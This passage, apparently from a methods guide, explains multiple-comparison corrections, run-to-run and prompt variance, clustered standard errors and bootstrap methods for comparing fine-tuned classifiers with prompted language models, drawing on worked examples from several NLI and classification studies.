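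The false discovery rate is the proportion of significant results that are false, averaged over imagined repetitions of the whole study, with repetitions that find nothing counted as zero. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which runs many tests of whether a language model's preferences are coherent, explains that controlling the rate at 5% means at most about 5% of the results declared significant are expected to be false. This is easy to misread as a limit on the proportion of false findings in any one study. If no real differences exist, a procedure with a 5% false discovery rate finds something in at most 5% of repetitions, and every finding in those repetitions is false.

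### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The **Bonferroni** correction compares each of the m p-values with α/m, where α is the family-wise error rate the researcher will accept, usually 0.05. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an α/m chance of producing a false positive. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × α/m = α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

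**Holm** relaxes the threshold step by step:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. All the earlier ones are significant, and the rest are not.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. At most m − m₀ p-values can come before the smallest p-value from a true null, so Holm compares that p-value with a threshold of at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ p-values from true nulls to be α/m₀ or lower, which has a probability of at most α.

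**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × α/m.
3. Declare the k smallest p-values significant, including any that missed their own threshold.

Across m tests, a p-value threshold of t lets through at most about m × t false positives. If k results pass, false positives make up at most about m × t/k of them. The procedure uses the highest threshold that keeps m × t/k at or below α.

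Dror and colleagues' reanalysis of a study of product reviews shows how much the choice can matter. The study compared AE-SCL-SR and MSDA, two methods for adapting a sentiment classifier to products it was not trained on. There were four product types, so 12 combinations of training and test data. These are some of the p-values with their thresholds:

| Rank | Trained on → tested on | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
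|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kitchen → DVDs | 0.000002 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | kitchen → books | 0.0038 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | books → electronics | 0.0119 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| 10 | books → kitchen | 0.0268 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 11 | electronics → books | 0.4823 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |

Without correction, ten of the 12 differences are significant, all in favour of AE-SCL-SR. Bonferroni and Holm both keep six. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all ten.

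Every difference that is significant under the Bonferroni correction is also significant under Holm's, which sometimes finds more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni for deciding significance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models (15 pairs) on 1,497 exam questions. Five pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. In a second analysis with a different statistical model, the third-smallest p-value was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Holm's threshold at that rank is 0.05/13 = 0.0038, so that difference would have been significant under Holm's correction.

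Many papers report adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of the m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, capping each result at 1. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match, which produces ties. When *evalci* reanalysed the accuracies of nine language models, three of the 36 pairs had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065.

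### A family of four tests

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) tested 19 models on choosing which of five medical specialties suited a patient, using 546 descriptions of symptoms in everyday Bangla. The five prompted models, all used zero-shot, scored between 88.3% and 90.3%. The best fine-tuned classifier, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 86.3%, even though its 2,184 training examples came from the same source as the test data.

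They ran McNemar's test on four pairs of models. Two of the models, an SVM and a Bi-LSTM, are older types of classifier trained without a pretrained encoder.

| Pair | Discordant examples | p | Multiply by | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM vs Bi-LSTM | 51 to 22 | 0.0010 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Gemini vs Grok | 17 to 6 | 0.0347 | 3 | 0.104 |
| XLM-RoBERTa vs Grok | 28 to 39 | 0.2218 | 2 | 0.444 |
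| SVM vs XLM-RoBERTa | 31 to 38 | 0.4701 | 1 | 0.470 |

Gemini's lead over Grok is significant on its own but not after correcting for four tests. It is also not significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, whose threshold at rank 2 is 0.025.

Even a p of 0.104 is probably too low for the comparison between Gemini and Grok. They were the most and least accurate of the five prompted models, which was known only after the results were in. Testing them therefore amounts to picking the largest of ten pairwise differences in accuracy, and a Bonferroni correction for all ten gives an adjusted p of 0.35. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the four pairs they tested and that they never tested Gemini against a trained model. Gemini got 22 more narratives right than XLM-RoBERTa. If those two models had as many discordant examples as XLM-RoBERTa and Grok (67), p would be about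 0.01.

Correction also makes it more tempting to read non-significant results as ties. Ali and colleagues call the SVM "statistically indistinguishable" from XLM-RoBERTa and recommend it as a cheaper alternative, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.3 points in XLM-RoBERTa's favour to 1.7 points in the SVM's.

### Tests that share examples

The 40% and 79% figures assume independent tests, but tests on the same examples are usually dependent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally accurate models answering the same 400 questions and tested each of the six pairs. Without correction, at least one test gave a false positive in 19.2% of simulations, whereas 26.5% would be expected if the tests were independent. Bonferroni correction reduced the 19.2% to 4.2%.

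The expected number of false positives is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 whether or not the tests are dependent, but dependent tests tend to produce them together. Simulated studies with at least one false positive had about 1.6 on average, compared with 1.1 under independence. A model that happens to do well on the sampled questions will look better than several rivals at once, and a reader may think these wins confirm one another.

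Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence, but they can be stricter than necessary. In the extreme case of ten tests that always give the same result, the family-wise error rate is 5% without correction, and Bonferroni lowers it to 0.5%. Resampling methods avoid this waste. The max-T bootstrap, one of eleven strategies compared in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), can be applied to models with shared examples as follows:

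1. Resample the examples as in the paired bootstrap.
2. Compute all the test statistics, centred on zero, and record the largest in absolute value.
3. Repeat thousands of times, and use the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed as the threshold for every test.

If the tests are strongly dependent, the maxima are smaller and the threshold is lower.

Benjamini-Hochberg has a weaker guarantee than Holm. It controls the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, but pairwise comparisons among models do not generally meet either condition. Dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests, makes the guarantee hold under any dependence. For ten tests the divisor is 2.9, which removes much of the method's advantage over Holm.

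### Choosing the family

Whether a result stays significant after correction can depend on which other tests are in its family. Of Aluguvelly's ten p-values for ELECTRA against GPT-4o-mini on SNLI, seven are below 0.0001 and the others are 0.0008, 0.0036 and 0.1247. The 0.0036 is for the original ELECTRA's lead on the unaltered pairs. It is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 when the ten tests are treated as one family.

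Aluguvelly made the same comparisons on MultiNLI, and all 20 tests could reasonably be treated as one family. The lead, with p = 0.0036, is then no longer significant under Bonferroni, whose threshold is 0.0025, but it is significant under Holm. Eight of the SNLI p-values are smaller, so the lead's p-value ranks ninth or later whatever the MultiNLI results are, and its Holm threshold is at least 0.05/12 = 0.0042. All the smaller p-values pass too, so the procedure reaches it. With 21 tests the lead would still be significant under Holm, but with 22 that would depend on the other p-values.

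A researcher who chooses the family of tests after seeing the p-values can choose the conclusion. Fixing the family in advance prevents this, and the planned claim should determine which tests it includes. Suppose a paper will report that prompted models overtake classifiers under shift if they do so on at least one of five shifted test sets. All five tests then belong in one family, because a false positive on any of them would produce the claim. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) declares two families before any p-values are examined, one for claims about neighbours in a ranking and one for claims about all pairs.

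*evalci* argues that the family must include every comparison the researcher ran, not only those the paper highlights. Its reanalysis highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking but corrects for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight are not significant. Holm's correction would have given the same result with only those eight gaps in the family, because the three have the largest p-values in either family and so get the same multipliers of 3, 2 and 1. Adding tests with very small p-values to a Holm family does not change the multipliers for the remaining tests.

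A claim that one model wins on every test set needs no correction, because it requires every difference to be significant. If the claim is wrong, at least one of the differences is not real, and that difference has only a 5% chance of being significant. The retrained ELECTRA beat GPT-4o-mini on all five SNLI versions. The largest of the five p-values was 0.0008, which is therefore the p-value for the claim about all five.

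### On how many datasets does one model win?

Papers often count the test sets on which a model is significantly better. Each added test set is another chance for a false positive, so this count can be too high. Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's method for identifying which datasets show a real difference and a partial-conjunction test for estimating how many do.

Let k be the unknown number of datasets, out of N, on which model A is truly better. For a chosen number u, the null hypothesis is that k is less than u. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, there are two ways to test it:

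- **Bonferroni's version** multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by N − u + 1. It is valid under any dependence.
- **Fisher's version** drops the u − 1 smallest p-values, adds up the natural logarithms of the rest and multiplies by −2. It compares the result with a χ² distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. The datasets must be independent.

The researcher tests u = 1, 2, 3 and so on until a test fails, and reports the last u that passed as a lower bound on k. The chance that this bound exceeds k is at most α.

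For the 12 review combinations, Bonferroni's version gives 7 × 0.0038 = 0.027 at u = 6 and 6 × 0.0119 = 0.071 at u = 7, so AE-SCL-SR is better on at least six. Holm also identifies six, because the calculation is the same. Fisher's version gives ten, but it isn't valid here because each test set appears in three combinations.

Fisher's version is useful when many datasets each provide weak evidence. Dror and colleagues compared two programs that analyse sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of English text. Mate was ahead on all seven, but only two p-values were below 0.05, and the other five lay between 0.08 and 0.17. With Holm's correction, the difference was significant in only one genre. Fisher's version shows that Mate was better on at least five, because so many fairly small p-values are unlikely to occur together by chance, but it does not identify which five.

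Fisher's version can produce too many false wins when datasets are not independent. In a simulation with 100 partly correlated datasets and no real differences, it produced at least one false win 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni's. Dror and colleagues treat datasets as independent if they share no examples and neither is a transformation of the other. SNLI and HANS meet this definition, but Aluguvelly's five versions of SNLI do not.

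The p-values must also be one-sided, or losses will count as wins. Dror and colleagues report that MIMICK, a model that labels words with their parts of speech, beat its rival on at least 16 of 23 languages. But in their table MIMICK has the higher accuracy on only 13. The six languages counted as wins under Holm's procedure include Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, and MIMICK scored lower than its rival on all three.

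### Current practice

Recent comparisons often use the Holm correction. Lee and colleagues applied it across all 17 of their headline comparisons, and *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) applies it across 46 test sets, with a separate equivalence test for parity. Biswas and Dyer (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, used it with a paired bootstrap to study how best to train Bengali coreference models, and they report corrected p-values throughout. A reader who wants to group the tests into a different family would need the uncorrected p-values. Ali and colleagues report both. *Incoherent Values?* uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and treats all the tests on one language model as a family.

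*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compares eight language models on ten benchmarks, is unclear about which correction it used. Its methods section says Benjamini-Hochberg, chosen because it has more power than Bonferroni, but its results section reports p-values with Bonferroni correction. The two methods control different error rates, so a reader cannot tell which one the results control. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), by contrast, explicitly states that it applies no correction to a set of non-inferiority tests.

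### Arguments against correction

The practical objection to Bonferroni is that it reduces power. With ten tests, it replaces the 1.96 in the formula for the minimum detectable effect with 2.81. For ELECTRA and GPT-4o-mini on SNLI, this raises the smallest reliably detectable gap from 1.1 points to about 1.5. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Bonferroni roughly doubles the number of examples needed, according to a calculation in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*.

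However, the loss falls mostly on small differences. Even before correction, the test sets for those 40 pairs were too small to separate models that differed by 2 points or less. Among the ten pairs that differed by 2 to 5 points, correction raised the number unresolved from four to six. Of the 17 pairs that differed by 5 to 15 points, 16 stayed resolved. Researchers who can tolerate a few false positives can also use Benjamini-Hochberg, under which no difference above 5 points lost significance.

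Another objection is that correction penalises thoroughness, since the evidence that emoji hurt a classifier doesn't get weaker because the researcher also tested slang. The objection holds for a test that the researcher would have reported whatever the result, and a single main test named in advance needs no correction. But researchers usually highlight whichever differences turn out significant, and the more tests they run, the more likely they are to find a significant difference by chance alone.

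Bonferroni correction also limits the risk of picking the wrong winner when the true difference between two models is tiny. If every true difference is nonzero, the chance of picking any wrong winner across the whole family of comparisons is at most α/2. The correction is therefore useful even if two different models never have exactly the same accuracy, in which case a false positive in the strict sense cannot occur.

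Which tests belong in a family will always be partly a matter of judgement. Researchers can make this judgement matter less by reporting every uncorrected p-value and the number of tests they ran, so that readers can apply the Holm correction to the family they think is right.

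## Variation between training runs, prompts and groups of examples

A significant paired test between one trained classifier and one prompt, corrected or not, supports the claim that whichever scored higher would probably still do so on more examples of the same kind. It does not support the claim that fine-tuning beats prompting on such examples, because the gap also depends on the training run and the prompt, and the test used only one of each.

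A company that has already trained its classifier and written its prompt only needs to know how those two perform. Researchers usually want to compare methods, so they also have to measure how much results vary between training runs and between prompts.

### A hundred runs of one classifier

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data and settings. Only the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples changed. These are the accuracies, in percent:

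| Test pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, word-overlap rule right | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, word-overlap rule wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase in the premise | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – passive premise | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI pairs. But on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second, some runs were almost always wrong, while others were right two thirds of the time.

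Sampling of test pairs cannot explain this variation between runs. The category where the word-overlap rule fails has about 5,000 pairs, so an accuracy of 28% has a standard error of 0.6 points. The standard deviation between runs is about 19 times as large. On MultiNLI, the standard error from sampling is about 0.4 points, which is larger than the standard deviation between runs. A range of 1.2 points over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of only about 0.25.

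This is probably because MultiNLI contains very few pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, so a classifier can fit the training data about equally well whether or not it learns the rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many weight settings give equally low training loss, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 classifiers, in which the runs that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lay in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

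Some of the spread between runs on a single test set comes from the choice of test examples, because equally accurate classifiers fail on different ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. BERT-base's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true error was 0.21. For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. The 12 points on HANS also come almost entirely from real differences between runs, since sampling contributes so little.

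### The training program

Repeating a run with new seeds captures only some of the variation between research groups training the "same" classifier. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with two training programs, using the same optimiser and similar learning rates. Accuracy on MultiNLI was about 84% with both. Overall accuracy on HANS averaged 54% over three runs with the standard program and 69% over 16 runs with their own program. They attribute good results on HANS partly to longer fine-tuning, which barely affects MultiNLI accuracy. Earlier publications had reported HANS accuracies from 50.0% to 62.5% for BERT-base.

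Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, adopted the set-up of the 100-run study. Their ten runs, each with a different seed, averaged 52% on HANS, compared with 57% for the 100 runs. The published standard deviations imply that a ten-run average should vary by only about 1 point, so seeds alone are unlikely to explain the 5-point difference.

The size of a prompted model's lead therefore depends heavily on whose classifier it is compared with. Min and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o zero-shot with one template, and it scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS.

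| Fine-tuned classifier | Runs | MultiNLI | HANS | GPT-4o's lead on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, Min and colleagues | 10 | 84% | 52% | 30 points |
| BERT-base, the 100-run study | 100 | 84% | 57% | 25 points |
| BERT-base, Bhargava and colleagues' own program | 16 | 84% | 69% | 13 points |
| RoBERTa-large, Bhargava and colleagues' own program | 3 | 90% | 82% | none |

With 30,000 test pairs, the first three leads would all be highly significant, but a reader's impression of how far prompting is ahead would depend heavily on which one a paper reported.

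### Comparing training methods by single scores

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish a model, meaning one set of weights, from a learning approach, meaning the procedure that produced it. To show that a test on models is weak evidence about approaches, they compared an approach with itself. For each of seven tasks, such as finding names in text, they trained 100,000 copies of one network with different seeds and divided them into two groups of 50,000. A valid test of the approaches should find a significant difference between the groups in about 5% of comparisons.

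| What each side contributes | Significant differences, range over the seven tasks |
|---|---|
| One run | 10.7% to 34.5% |
| The best of 50 runs on the development set | 9.4% to 29.1% |
| The average of 25 runs | 4.6% to 5.2% |

The significance test works correctly, because one model often is better than the other. The mistake is to attribute the difference to the approach when it came from a favorable random seed.

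Picking the run that scores best on a development set, a separate labelled set for making such choices, helps only a little. A run's development score is its true accuracy plus chance error from the examples in the set, and the rank correlation between development and test scores never exceeded 0.42. Under shift, picking runs this way may not help at all, since BERT runs with nearly the same MultiNLI accuracy can differ by 50 points on a part of HANS.

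Reimers and Gurevych used a network that predates pretrained encoders, and the BERT runs were more consistent on MultiNLI than many of theirs. The problem is worse on HANS. If the accuracies of the 100 BERT runs are roughly normally distributed, more than nine in ten pairs of runs would differ significantly on the 5,000 sentence pairs where word overlap misleads, so a researcher could report a second run of BERT as an improvement on the first.

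### Prompts and repeated calls

The prompted model has no training seed, but its score depends on the wording of the prompt, the choice and order of any examples, the rule that turns an answer into a label, and chance in each call. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score in two:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from some questions being harder than others. Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve half the problems needs a difference of 11 points for significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

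Results vary much less between **repeated calls** when the model only has to name a label. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times with each prompt at temperature 0. On two sentiment datasets and one of news topics, the standard deviation of macro-F1 across runs was 0.01 to 0.25 points. Three fine-tuned encoders varied by 0.07 to 0.23 points between seeds on the same data. None of these datasets involved distribution shift, so the encoders' figures do not apply to shifted test sets such as HANS.

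Language models that grade other models' answers vary far more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated calls on the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. A graded score leaves more room for variation than NLI's choice among three labels, so this figure is not an estimate for NLI.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes prediction variance but can increase data variance. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one answer per question at temperature 1, the variance per question is 1/4, of which 1/12 is data variance and 1/6 is prediction variance. Averaging four answers per question halves the total to 1/8. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance is again 1/4, but it is all data variance, which repetition cannot reduce. If the model's label probabilities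 are available, using them directly removes the prediction variance without repetition. Temperature 0 is still the right setting for studying a system that will run at temperature 0.

The effect of a prompt's wording depends on the model. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which again studies models as graders, the choice of prompting strategy accounts for 1.2% of the variance in scores on average over the models. The interaction between strategy and model accounts for 5.6%, so a strategy that raises one model's scores can leave another's unchanged or lower them. Researchers therefore can't assume that prompt sensitivity measured on one model holds for another.

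Averaging over prompts makes sense only if they are versions of the same prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to share the task, the inserted text, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Adding worked examples changes more than the wording and can have a large effect. On one of Valdes Gonzalez's sentiment datasets, it raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 87.0 to 90.5, a gain of about 50 times the standard deviation between repeated calls. On news topics, it lowered Claude's macro-F1 from 91.4 to 90.6.

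Measuring the effect of **example order** requires separate runs with different orders. Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders. Valdes Gonzalez kept one set of examples in one order, which is a single draw from all the possible few-shot prompts. If each prompt uses newly drawn examples in a new order, the measured spread includes variation from both.

The rule for **answer parsing** stays the same across repetitions, so averaging over them does not remove its effect. If 3% of a model's answers match no label, counting them as errors gives a score up to 3 points lower than searching them for the intended label. The remedy is to report the score under each reasonable rule and publish the raw answers.

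**Silent updates** cause a similar problem. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a provider can change the model behind an API without the user's involvement. If all the calls in a study come before such a change, agreement among them can't reveal it. Researchers can request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, record when they made the calls, and rerun a fixed part of the test set at the end.

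### Examples that share a premise

Even a claim about one classifier and one prompt needs a correct standard error, which has to account for dependence between examples. SNLI's examples are not fully independent because three hypotheses share each caption. If a caption describes an unusual scene, a model may fail on all three, so those results contain less information than results on three unrelated captions. HANS pairs built from the same template are even less independent.

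Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the group rather than the example as the unit of sampling. For each example, let d be 1 if only the classifier is right, −1 if only the prompted model is right and 0 otherwise. For each premise c, let n_c be its number of examples and S_c the sum of their d values. With d̄ as the average of d over all n examples, the formula amounts to:

SE = √[Σ (S_c − n_c × d̄)²] / n

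Here is an invented test set of 100 premises with three hypotheses each:

| Number of premises | S_c |
|---|---|
| 8 | +3 |
| 6 | +1 |
| 79 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 |

Suppose d never takes both signs within one premise. The classifier alone is then right on 30 examples and the prompted model alone on 15, so the gap is 15/300, or 5 points. The ordinary paired formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 9.3, which excludes zero. In the clustered formula, n_c × d̄ is 0.15 for every premise and the squares sum to 114.75. The standard error is therefore √114.75/300, or 3.6 points, and the 95% interval is −2.0 to 12.0, which includes zero.

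The size of the correction varies widely in real data. Miller found that clustered standard errors for the accuracy of single models were 1.10 times the ordinary ones on one reading-comprehension test and 3.05 times on another, which had 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

With three examples per premise, clustering can multiply the standard error by at most √3, or about 1.7. Aluguvelly's gap of 1.17 points between ELECTRA and GPT-4o-mini on SNLI had a paired standard error of 0.40 points. Clustering could raise this to at most 0.69, and the gap would then not be significant even at the 0.05 level. The true factor is probably smaller, because the three hypotheses have different labels and test different things. The 6-point deficit with filler words would stay significant even with the maximum factor.

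The 30,000 pairs in HANS cover only 30 sentence constructions. For a claim about English syntax in general, each construction is one cluster, so the sample size is closer to 30 than to 30,000.

McNemar's test has no place for clusters, but the bootstrap adapts easily. *evalci* has a function that resamples whole clusters instead of single examples.

### Resampling runs, prompts and examples together

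Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, extend the bootstrap to several sources of variation at once. Their Multi-Bootstrap draws seeds and test examples with replacement in every round. For a classifier against a prompted model it can work like this:

1. Train the classifier with several seeds, and run the prompted model with several prompts. Keep every answer to every example.
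2. Draw as many seeds as there are, with replacement. Do the same for the prompts and, separately, for the premises, keeping each premise's examples together.
3. On the drawn examples, subtract the average accuracy of the drawn prompts from that of the drawn seeds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and take the confidence interval from the differences as in the paired bootstrap.

If the model answered several times under one prompt, those answers should be averaged first. A test of whether the gap changed under shift should use the same drawn seeds and prompts for the original and the shifted data.

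Sellam and colleagues show why resampling has to include both seeds and examples. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 pretraining seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132.

The squared standard error of the gap is roughly a sum:

SE² ≈ (seed variance / number of seeds) + (prompt variance / number of prompts) + squared clustered SE from the examples

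On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, variation between BERT training runs contributes a standard error of 12 points with one run, 3.8 with ten and 2.4 with 25. The 5,000 examples contribute less than 1 point, so adding runs reduces the total error much more than adding examples. On MultiNLI, a single run contributes only about a quarter of a point.

| Training runs | Prompts | What a significant result supports |
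|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | This classifier beats the model with this prompt |
| 10 | 1 | This training method beats the model with this prompt |
| 1 | 10 | This classifier beats the model with prompts of this kind |
| 10 | 10 | This training method beats the model with prompts of this kind |

Testing extra prompts is cheap. At the January 2026 prices in Valdes Gonzalez's study, a million zero-shot GPT-4o requests on short sentences cost $192, so ten prompts on 10,000 NLI pairs of similar length would cost about $20. Each extra training run repeats the fine-tuning, which for BERT-base on MultiNLI means several passes over 393,000 pairs.

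Three seeds, a common choice, are too few for this bootstrap. It underestimates the variance due to seeds by a third on average, because three draws with replacement from three seeds often include the same seed more than once. Reimers and Gurevych advise at least six runs, the minimum for a Wilcoxon test to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Studies also use too few prompts, and the ten prompts a researcher uses are not a random sample from any larger population.

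An average over prompts or training runs can understate the performance practitioners would get, because they try several and keep the best. Selection is then part of the method under study, so a fair test repeats it. Each repetition draws a new set of candidate prompts, chooses one on development data and scores it on the test set. The classifier should be selected and tested in the same way, with the same amount of labelled data for choosing.

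Pretraining also causes variation, which none of the four designs includes. McCoy, Min and Linzen kept BERT's pretrained weights fixed and expected results to vary even more if those weights also varied. Pretraining one BERT-base model took Sellam and colleagues about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips. They released all 25 of their models, so other researchers can vary the pretraining seed and only need to do the fine-tuning. Outside researchers cannot do this for GPT-4o, so conclusions about it apply to a single pretrained model.

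## Replacing trained classifiers on their own test data

A prompted model that trails a fine-tuned classifier on unshifted data has to make up that gap to overtake it under shift. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the gap by running prompted models on test data from the same source as the classifier's training data.

### One model in place of many

The broadest comparison is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, in which Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifiers and other predictors of 24 published papers with a decision model. A decision model is a language model that takes a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Its weights don't change, so it belongs with the prompted models. The main one they used was Jev, from TypeSafe AI.

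The answer format itself does not seem to reduce accuracy. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) found in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* that OpenAI's decision model and GPT-6 Luna, the ordinary language model it runs on, had average macro-F1 scores that were equivalent to within one point.

Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 papers from four conferences and chose 24 before running any model. They picked 15 of these as likely hard cases. For each task, they wrote a question from the paper's label definitions, without worked examples, and scored Jev with the paper's metric on a 0–100 scale. They kept each paper's test split where they could and rebuilt a few. One paper had no comparable test set, which left 46 English test sets from 23 papers.

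They counted Jev as matching or beating a paper's method if it scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower. It did so on 12 of the 46 test sets, but the result depended heavily on what it was replacing:

| Paper's method | Test sets | Jev matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the paper's labelled data | 38 | 4 |
| Not trained on the paper's labelled data | 8 | 8 |

Even the four successes against trained methods are modest. Two of those methods were trained on only a few examples (5-shot and 50-shot). Jev matched one of the other two and beat the other by 0.6 points.

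The untrained methods mostly did simpler tasks, such as judging whether a statement is true, so training is not the only difference between the two rows. But Jev did not win on every simple task. Of the six test sets with just two labels, it lost only on the one with a trained method. On that task, identifying harmful life advice on Reddit, the trained classifier scored 96.5 and Jev scored 78.4.

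Two of the 46 test sets cover natural language inference (NLI). INLI distinguishes entailments stated in a premise from those only implied by it. For example, "She eats like a bird" implies that she eats little. The paper's method scored 92.4% and Jev scored 76.8%. On MISMATCHED, which contains sentence pairs from research papers, the corresponding macro-F1 scores were 78.2 and 71.2.

Three decision models from other companies showed a similar pattern, with the same outcome group as Jev on 37 to 41 of the 45 test sets they ran on. The overall share of 12 in 46 is less meaningful because it depends on which papers Šuppa and Kopčan chose.

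### Matching a score and establishing a match

The 0.5-point rule compares two numbers and ignores sampling variation. In a second analysis, Šuppa and Kopčan resampled the test examples 10,000 times and tested Jev's difference from each published score, with Holm correction over the 46 test sets. They also ran an equivalence test with a 1-point margin. Combining the two analyses gives this table:

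| Under the 0.5-point rule | Significantly above | At parity | Significantly below | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev matched or beat the method (12) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Jev fell short (34) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 4 |

The counts differ because a score as high as the published one does not establish that the two systems are equally good. On BIORC800, a set of 160 medical abstracts, Jev and the paper's method both scored 90.8. This is a match under the rule, but the result is inconclusive because 160 abstracts are too few to rule out a true difference of more than a point.

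At an accuracy of 90%, even two identical scores would need about 2,400 independent examples to establish parity within 1 point.

A paired test would have been better, but it requires the published systems' answers to each example, and Šuppa and Kopčan used only the published scores. They treated each published score as exact, except on 15 test sets where the paper reporting the score had used different examples. For those sets, they gave the published score the same sampling variance as Jev's.

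Treating the published score as exact can make the standard error of the difference too large or too small. If both systems have the same standard error and their results have correlation r, the squared standard error of the difference is 2(1 − r) times that of one system, so treating the score as exact is right only when r is 0.5. At the correlation of about 0.24 estimated earlier for ELECTRA and GPT-4o-mini, the correct standard error would be 1.23 times the one this method gives. Because the answers are missing, readers also can't tell which examples only one system gets right, and the published scores don't include an estimate of how much another training run would change them.

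Little of this casts doubt on the main result. Of the 34 shortfalls, 30 are at least 7 points, so few would probably lose statistical significance if the intervals were somewhat wider.

### Conventions that label names leave out

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls. For 18 of them, the cause was an annotation convention, a rule the annotators followed that the label's name does not state. For example, one dataset of hateful posts has the label "Incitement to Violence", which annotators also gave to posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev gave that label to 85 of the 900 test posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

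They attributed four other shortfalls to very large label sets, one to Jev's rounding of probabilities, and 11 to other or unclear causes. A language model drafted the list, and one of the two researchers checked it and changed seven entries, so the figure of 18 is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

If unstated conventions cause errors, stating them should help. A test of this used 65 sentences that state a convention, taken from questions that an automatic search had written with the help of labelled examples. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised scores by 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), while using the full questions from the search raised them by 14.4 points. Deleting the 65 sentences from the full questions lowered scores by only 1.3 points, which was not significant and not clearly more than deleting the same amount of other text did.

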